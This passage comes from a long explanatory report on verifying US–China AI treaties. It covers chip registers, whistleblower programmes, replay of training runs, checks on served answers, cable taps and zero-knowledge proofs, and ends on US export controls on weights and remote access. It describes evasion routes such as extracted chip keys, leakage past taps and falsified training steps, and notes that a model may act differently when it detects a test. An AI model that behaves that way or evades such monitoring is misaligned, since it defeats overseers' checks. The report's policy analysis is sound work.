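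| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The technical layers would take an industrial effort. Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Meters and cable taps could be added to existing chips, but an accurate system might need one for every chip, or millions of devices. Each side would also want to take some of these devices apart to check that the other had not turned them into spying equipment.

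The first odd reading from any layer is unlikely to settle whether a government has broken the treaty. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. A government could refuse at any stage, but the treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation.

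### What the staff know

Inspectors could start soonest with the three layers that depend on people, because these need no new hardware. Training a leading model takes many employees, and a government that breaks a treaty has to trust all of them to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for some earlier models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who could notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain the data centres.

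In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so that they could recognise a lie. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, because if only employees with suspicions asked for meetings, their government would know whom to watch. The programme could pay rewards and accept anonymous reports. To protect trade secrets, it could limit reports to matters the treaty covers.

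The more people are involved in a violation, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of 300 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. With 30 people, it is 26 per cent. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful for a team that a security service has picked for loyalty and keeps under surveillance.

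Interviews could draw out information that employees would not volunteer. Inspectors would ask several employees about the same training run and compare the answers. Better lie detectors would make the interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs. In response, they consider requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse such work and report it, although somebody could remove that training.

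National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors. In August 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that US agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. Smaller countries could not do the same, but Baker and colleagues suggest that they might trust the United States and China to watch each other closely.

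These methods would probably work better in some countries than in others. An engineer takes a much smaller risk by talking to inspectors in a country with a free press and independent courts than in a police state. A government that suspected this imbalance would hesitate to rely on the other side's whistleblowers.

### How soon states could do this

Much of this work goes back to Baker's 2023 comparison with nuclear arms control. Later studies detail the preparations Baker thought necessary and differ on how long they would take.

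Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be, and still concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology. They are less optimistic about verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Scher and Thiergart also think states could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, but they assume strong political will and extensive access for inspectors. Most of the technical methods they review need years of research first. An exception might be a secure processor that inspectors attach to an existing chip to check its work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

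Ansari is less hopeful. He rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, from ready for use to speculative, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then, he warns, advanced chip-making may no longer be concentrated in a few places, and a register that starts at the factory depends on that concentration.

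Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between new chips and refitted old ones. *Article V*, a draft treaty provision on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that owners could refit existing chips in one to two years if somebody were already tracking them. Under the provision, governments would gather the chips in monitored sites until they were secure, which would be faster than refitting them but much more intrusive for the owners.

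These estimates all come from desk research and conversations with experts. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested" and that states could probably evade the hardware layers until much more research is done. The timelines for inspections and cameras deserve more confidence because the IAEA has used both for decades.

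### A plan for the United States and China

Several groups have drafted agreements for such a regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track chips to verify the cap. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a year-by-year plan in which the two countries delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group, which forecasts AI developments, calls this "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

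According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, the two governments would place auditors in the chip factories and find existing chips, using sales records for those outside the largest data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments would then move nearly all the chips they found to licensed "whitesites", which the other side could inspect. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add at most 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

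Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5 per cent of them, the share the AI Futures Project expects a search to miss, would leave it with 30,000, enough to complete the run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. A treaty that banned every run of that size would therefore fail even if the search went as well as expected.

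Plan A tolerates this because it aims to keep secret projects far behind the monitored ones, which would have about 65 times as much computing power. Plan A calculates that a government using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming the computing power needed for training does not fall sharply in the meantime. Whether the secret project can steal a finished model also matters a great deal, because 30,000 chips could run thousands of copies even though they are too few to compete in training.

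### Smuggled chips and home-made chips

Smuggling is the best evidence against a register, because outsiders evidently do not know how many chips China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap of about 40 times the number of chips in the training example.

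Kokotajlo replies that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the monitored ones. Moreover, the smugglers were evading export controls that China never accepted, whereas a treaty would require China to declare the chips, whoever had sold them. Factory records would also show how many chips should exist, so a large undeclared stock would leave a gap in the accounts. Inspectors could see the gap without knowing which country held the missing chips, and false sales papers from a third country might send them to the wrong one. The 98.5 per cent figure is hard to accept until somebody has tried a census.

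A more far-fetched worry is that a state could avoid specialised chips and train on ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) replies that the largest successful training run on scattered machines was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and a government could hardly use that many in secret.

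Chips that China makes itself are a bigger and growing problem. Measured by rated speed, Huawei's chips now give China more AI computing power than Nvidia's do, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Nvidia's sales records don't cover Huawei's chips, and TSMC's don't cover any made in a Chinese factory. But according to Plan A, Huawei's chips also come from a handful of factories, mostly those of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, where American auditors could count them.

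But the auditors could work there only if China let them in. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree, partly because it is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie. That incentive weakens as Chinese models catch up. Without an agreement, the United States could still trace many of the chips its own companies design, but it would have to estimate Huawei's output without entering its factories.

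## The case for checking the model and its computations directly

Even with a complete register of chips, inspectors would know only how much computing a country could do. Researchers who favour direct checks want to establish what the chips did and which model they produced. They start from the fact that copies of a model are exact, which is also what troubles the sceptics most. Exact copies are hard to count, but inspectors can recognise a particular model with certainty. They can also repeat a recorded computation and expect the same result, or nearly the same.

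### Fingerprints of weights and records

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It is typically 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. In a hash commitment, a developer gives inspectors the hash of a model, say in January, without revealing the model. If the inspectors get to examine the file in June, they hash it again, and a match shows that it is the same file.

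A training run leaves too many records to hand over one by one, so a developer can combine them in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The developer can later prove that any one of a million records belongs to the tree by showing 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Hashing is decades old and takes little computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the intermediate values from one use of a model with 7 billion parameters took 5.8 milliseconds. But a commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. The record may already have been false, and the developer may have other models whose hashes it never handed over.

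### Recomputing part of a training run

Inspectors can check a training record by repeating some of the training. Training proceeds in steps, each using one batch of examples. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals, note which examples the software read in between, and commit to these records. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, load the weights saved at the start of each, run the same steps on the same examples, and compare the result with the next saved weights.

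The developer has to commit before the inspectors choose which parts of the training run to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, picks segments using a random number generated only after the scientist has committed, so nobody can prepare just those segments. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same kind of commitment to stop a trainer from altering the saved weights after learning which intervals it must reveal.

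Inspectors need surprisingly few checks. Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded steps are false and the inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true step, so the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The chance that checks will catch a false record depends on what share of the record is false, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion steps as on a million if the same share is false.

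| Steps checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

Replaying 300 steps is also practical. If a run of 10^26 operations consists of a million steps, 300 of them take 3 × 10^22 operations. A thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier would finish in about 21 hours.

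Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that adds a record of every training step to a signed chain and replays about 1 per cent of the steps while training continues. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. When they added undeclared text to the training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, the system almost always detected it. A much smaller falsification would probably go undetected. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, a developer who needs to falsify only ten steps will avoid detection about nine times in ten.

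The system depends on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour. That may be reasonable for the academic researchers they had in mind, but inspectors could hardly assume it of a government with a large intelligence service. Kimi K3 is also about 1,400 times larger than the largest model Liu and Sharma tested.

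Scher and Thiergart propose doing the replay in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer would submit the full training record, which would let inspectors verify practically everything about the run, including the model's architecture and its data. Each chip could occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory to tie the record to real machines. Scher and Thiergart think this feature would take one to five years to develop.

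Checking training also requires storage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) and later replays a sample on secure hardware. The system lengthened training by 11 to 36 per cent. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

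### Checking the answers a service gives

A developer might show inspectors one model and serve customers another. Inspectors can test for this by putting a customer's question to their own copy of the declared model and comparing the answers, but the answers often differ even when the developer is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that small difference can lead the model to choose another word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times.

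Karvonen and colleagues reduced this variation by having both sides use the same seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices between likely words. More than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) then matched, and the remaining mismatches showed whether the provider was running the declared model. If the provider had compressed the weights to four bits each, 300 tokens were enough to detect this almost without error. The method costs the provider nothing extra. It was less reliable when the two sides used different types of chip. In that case, with one model, it did not reliably detect a slight change in the setting that controls how random the answers are.

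Customers already have a use for such checks. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' hosted versions of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, scored only 61 to 72 per cent for similarity to a reference version in how they called outside tools.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that the match can be exact. Nearly all the apparent randomness came from conditions that a provider can record, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with a few routines for compressed models. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of a small model's calculations on several types of Nvidia chip. Cankaya works at the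 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted one of the proposed treaties on superintelligence.

An earlier method of getting identical answers reduced a server's output by about 20 per cent, whereas this one requires the provider to log one extra number each time the model runs. An exact match also prevents the provider from hiding a message in the rounding errors.

Nobody has shown that this kind of replay works for a large training run. In a comment on Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader objected that every component would have to behave identically, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, and that any software update could make the results differ. Cankaya replied that software for running models is already mostly predictable but that training is a different matter, and suggested starting with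 the answers models give to users. Inspectors of training could accept a small difference between the original and the replay, as *SciCheck* does, though any tolerance leaves some room to cheat.

### Chips that sign for their own work

Attestation is quicker than replay and needs no second set of machines. When a computer starts up, its chip hashes the software about to run and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the approved software also reports the hash of the model it has loaded, inspectors can confirm that a genuine chip is running the declared model. Confidential computing, which shields the work in progress from the machine's operator, makes it harder to swap the model afterwards.

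Recent Nvidia chips already offer both features. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), from the team behind Harack and colleagues' report, judges that they can support verification today on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. It estimates that a scalable system for the most sensitive computations would take a few years of intense effort.

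The weakness is that inspectors have to trust the chip. A state that extracts the key can sign anything, and other states have no reason to believe any signature if they distrust the chip's manufacturer. China and the United States would presumably have such doubts about each other's processors, including those from Huawei. Cankaya's draft cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip without adding circuits, by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

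### Taps on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for recording all data entering or leaving a data centre without altering the AI chips. On each cable between the computers and the outside world, a glass splitter would send a copy of the light to a tap, which would hash the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. The data centre's owner would keep the traffic itself and see every outgoing hash, to make sure the tap sent nothing else.

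Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The owner would have to produce the matching traffic in a sealed room on its own site, where computers would rerun the work and check whether it accounted for the traffic. In Cankaya's draft, the room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, and a verdict would be released only if they agreed. If the owner couldn't produce traffic that fit a hash, it would fail the test. If the rerun gave a different result, someone would have to find out whether the owner had cheated or a machine had made an error.

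The two sides would only have to agree that simple parts such as glass splitters are sound, and both can examine those parts under a microscope. An owner might still try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. According to the draft, defences could plausibly keep this leakage below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to leak, but a two-kilobyte answer would take only 16 seconds.

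Training is harder to monitor than running models for customers because so much of the traffic stays inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues calculate that the data from a single tap on the internal links would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to take samples. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a conference paper, proposes checking only that a data centre is not training a leading model. The tests would look for a property that, the paper argues, inference naturally has and such training cannot have. The owner would therefore not need to reveal what else the machines were doing.

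The hardware exists only in designs and small pilots. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines taps with the DiFR method on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The training run in the earlier example used about 4,000 servers. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

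### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room. The developer would prove mathematically that a committed model produced a given answer, and the inspectors would learn nothing else about the model.

Such proofs rely on random checks. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Inspectors can check this without repeating the multiplication. They choose a random list of numbers, multiply B by the list and then A by the result, and compare the answer with C times the list. This takes far less work, and a few repetitions make the chance of missing a false C negligible. Running a model consists largely of multiplying tables like these. Practical proof systems use related tests and add commitments, so that inspectors can check the arithmetic without seeing the weights.

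Inspectors can check a proof quickly, but the developer needs a long time to produce one because it has to redo the computation with much larger whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters took 249 to 341 times as long as running it, and proving one step of fine-tuning took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long. At the upper end, a step that ran in about 0.02 seconds took more than four minutes to prove.

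Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs could cover even the largest training runs. But at the overhead Xia and colleagues measured, the proofs would not be worth the computing they require. If the overhead stayed at 11,000 times, proving 300 steps of a million-step run would take as much computing as 3.3 million ordinary steps, more than three times the whole run.

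Proofs of served answers are closer to practical, because inspectors can sample those too. In Cankaya's draft, a hypothetical company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. With a model of 13 billion parameters, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers came from undeclared work. That could still include nearly 5 million answers a day. Sampling would expose a large secret operation on declared machines, but not the few answers somebody might need to plan an attack.

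*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove how a model was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the model gets. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. Under a treaty, an auditor could use this method to test a secret model for dangerous knowledge. The proof would not show how the developer trained the model or how the model behaves on other questions.

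Faster methods provide less secrecy or certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals the values along one path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. This cuts the developer's computing time from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds, but inspectors see the weights on that path.

Xia and colleagues warn that even a full, valid proof does not show that a large model did the work, because a developer can keep the declared number of parameters but choose weights that make most of them irrelevant. The software is also immature. In one version they tested, someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

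### Work that nobody declared

All of these methods rely on records that a developer hands over or on machines that inspectors already watch. Checking more of the declared steps would not reveal a training run on chips the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya's draft leaves the search for secret data centres to others, and when a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and had to be solved first. Direct checks can therefore supplement a chip register but not replace it.

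They also do little about copies stolen or downloaded before the taps were installed. A hash helps only if an investigator has found such a copy and its holder has not altered it.

Even when a developer declares its work honestly, someone has to decide whether that work breaks the rules. Cankaya's draft would give this job to AI programs that read the sampled traffic and flag forbidden uses. Readers of the draft objected that the programs would raise many false alarms, so inspectors would learn to ignore warnings and a cheat could go unnoticed. If one honest answer in 1,000 set off an alarm, 11,000 checks a day would produce 11 false alarms a day at a single company.

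### A proposal to regulate weights

Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, would build arms control law on such tools. They want treaties to regulate model weights and training provenance, meaning the record of how a developer made the model, instead of hardware. A formula would sort high-risk models into legal tiers:

R = α · log10(C) + β · D + γ · A

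R is the risk score, C is the amount of computing, D is the sensitivity of the data, and A is an index of the system's autonomy. The coefficients α, β and γ set how much C, D and A count towards the score. An international AI oversight body would monitor compliance using zero-knowledge proofs and watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model or its output.

Unlike chip counting, the formula can reflect that a small model trained on weapons data may be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. But its results depend almost entirely on the coefficients. The logarithm rises by one each time the computing grows tenfold, so it is six higher for a chatbot trained with 10^26 operations than for a drone-targeting model trained with 10^20. If their data are equally sensitive and the autonomy index is zero for the chatbot and one for the drone model, the drone model scores higher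 only if γ is more than six times α. Governments would have to negotiate that ratio, and each would know which of its own systems a given value would cover.

Inspectors could check the computing term by replaying part of the training. The other two terms require judgement. How autonomous a system is depends largely on the software and permissions around the model, which an operator can change after the inspectors leave. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how a trainer might prove where the training data came from. The trainer commits to a list of data sources and rules about which data are allowed, then proves that every batch came from the permitted set. The proof would not show whether the trainer had labelled the sources honestly.

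Li and colleagues also want their monitors to verify, without seeing state secrets, that models respect humanitarian constraints. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model passed a precisely defined test, so somebody would first have to turn those constraints into such a test. The larger difficulty is that a state has to admit that a model exists before anyone can prove anything about it. If a treaty no longer provided for monitoring hardware, inspectors would lose one of the main ways of finding models that a state keeps secret.

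### A Chinese argument for proof

Some of the interest in cryptographic checks comes from China. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that Washington and Beijing have each given the other good reason for suspicion. She complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American companies' products, and that those standards also shut out competitors. She concedes that even a sincere open safety pledge gives Washington little reassurance without outside verification.

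Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, the reverse of what diplomats often propose, because Cold War arms control began with seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other. She wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to develop tests that third parties can repeat, along with tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

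That is true of small computations, but the resource requirements Xia and colleagues measured show that it is far from true of training a leading model. Dong acknowledges that governments would still argue over where to draw the red lines and who supplies the test data, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. She therefore wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

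Dong writes as an academic, and her article does not commit the Chinese government to anything. She also does not say whether China should let foreign inspectors examine the cables in its data centres or install their own computers there. Until proofs take thousands of times less computation, inspectors who want to check a large training run will need that kind of access, or a data centre elsewhere that China is willing to send its training records to.

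## The case for national export controls on models and remote access

Supporters of export controls want governments to act without waiting for China to open its data centres. A government can already require a licence for anything its own companies send abroad and prosecute those who export without one. It could require licences for model files, for the chips that train and run models, or for foreigners' remote access to those chips. Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would be a disastrous mistake and want Washington to use such powers on its own.

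Since January 2025, the United States has adopted a control on model files and withdrawn it without enforcing it. It has kept its older controls on chips, and in November 2026 it began using them to restrict remote access as well.

### Exports that weigh nothing

Export law covered software long before modern AI. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so sending one abroad took the same kind of licence as sending a weapon. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached computers overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Enthusiasts later printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and scanned it back into a computer in Europe.

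The government gradually relaxed its controls on encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list for civilian goods. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. From January 2000 people could export published encryption source code if they notified the government. Sending software over a network still counts as an export, but US law mostly does not restrict what anyone can freely obtain.

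The Wassenaar Arrangement works in much the same way. Through it, 42 countries, including Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its lists cover software and technical information as well as equipment, and in 2006 its members agreed on advice for policing "intangible" transfers, such as those by email or download. Each member issues licences under its own law, and no inspector checks how strictly it does so.

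Using a computer from abroad is harder to classify, because nothing on a control list has to cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, settled the question in a series of advisory opinions. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data its customers store. Letting foreign technicians maintain its systems therefore did not by itself require the provider to get a "deemed export" licence, which US law requires for showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

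BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the agency has also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. These opinions suited an industry that sold email and accounting software. They also allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia that American companies could not lawfully ship to China.

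### A licence for the weights

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in an attempt to require export licences for model weights. The rule added a category, 4E091, to the US control list for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A training run of that size would take about 90 days on 32,000 H100 chips. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, but companies from a short list of allied countries were exempt if they stored the weights in secure facilities.

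BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the control to weights that a foreign data centre produced with American-controlled chips, a provision lawyers call a foreign direct product rule. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model in São Paulo on Nvidia chips would have needed Washington's permission to send the weights to Argentina, although neither the company nor the file had ever been in the United States. Since most developers outside China train on American-designed chips, the rule would have given Washington some control over most of the world's largest models.

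The control also still applied to a foreign model after someone trained it further or compressed its weights. In principle, that covered the altered copies that digital fingerprints miss, but an official who found a suspicious file would still have had to prove which model it came from.

The rule dealt with rented chips mainly by requiring promises from chip buyers and expecting cloud providers to question their customers. Buyers who used the allied exemption for chips had to certify that they would not rent them to companies from outside the listed countries for training controlled models. A cloud provider helping such a company with training was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the finished model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

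The exemption for published weights limited what the controls could achieve. An American developer would have needed a licence to send its closed weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. Published weights were exempt because a licence is of little use once anyone can have the file, and because the encryption disputes had shown how hard it is to restrict publication. Still, the exemption meant that the controls depended on developers wanting to keep their best models closed.

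### In force but not enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 12 and 13 May, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and was rescinding it. The department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Industry and American allies had been protesting the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

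Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, what the Commerce Department's announcement had done. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026, found that the Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce completed the formal process of rescinding it. Commerce had argued that its announcement only opened that process and described how it would use its discretion in the meantime. GAO disagreed, because the department had ordered its staff not to enforce the rule at all. GAO concluded that this blanket policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

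The decision gave Congress grounds to vote on the policy but did not require Commerce to enforce anything. The control on weights therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months while officials had instructions to ignore it, and law firms still described it as codified.

On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule took effect that formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. The United States now has no general licence requirement for AI model weights. Commerce can still impose one on a single company by sending it a notice known as an is-informed letter.

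### Megaspeed

The new rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

Renting out those chips was lawful under the 2009 opinion, but American investigators suspected Megaspeed of helping to send the hardware itself to China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean officers and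 interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

The Commerce and Justice departments released this timeline only in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times had reported on those ties in 2025. Some American officials suspect the former Megaspeed executive of links with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

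On 8 December federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a Chinese businessman over the shipments. *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. He allegedly conspired with two people from the American server maker Super Micro to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion. At the $30,000 per H100 used earlier, that sum would buy about 83,000 chips, more than twice as many as the 90-day training run needs. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, or Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals". One of the two Super Micro defendants has pleaded not guilty, and the other defendant and the businessman are fugitives.

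### From the chip to the connection

The House of Representatives had already tried to close the rental gap by statute, passing the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS require a licence for remote access even when no chip was shipped. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when the Commerce Department acted.

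The department relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences to export or re-export controlled items, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Its November rule therefore requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, or to transfer them within one, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on the embargo list.

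The rule sets the line at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS uses to compare chips:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or about $22 million worth of chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a Chinese company that rented 750 of them would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit is low enough to stop anyone from training a leading model in one data centre without a licence. It restricts the use of finished models much less, because 750 chips could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3.

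BIS tried to anticipate some obvious ways round the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as a single data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also continues to apply after the first sale, so an owner who bought chips for local customers needs a licence to turn them over to Chinese customers later. American chips remain controlled when they are put into a foreign-made machine.

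Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are, including who indirectly owns or controls them. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and the other listed countries must identify their end users.

The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt, but the exporter must still report the transaction. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise, and the new BIS rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer lacks official approval.

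BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant computing to the listed customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it wants or can buy from Huawei.

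The rule also contains claims about older rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Wiley's lawyers think the earlier opinions allowed such rentals and that the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. If a court agreed, Washington would struggle to punish past deals, and the case for passing the House bill would be stronger.

### Third countries, allies and Chinese reciprocity

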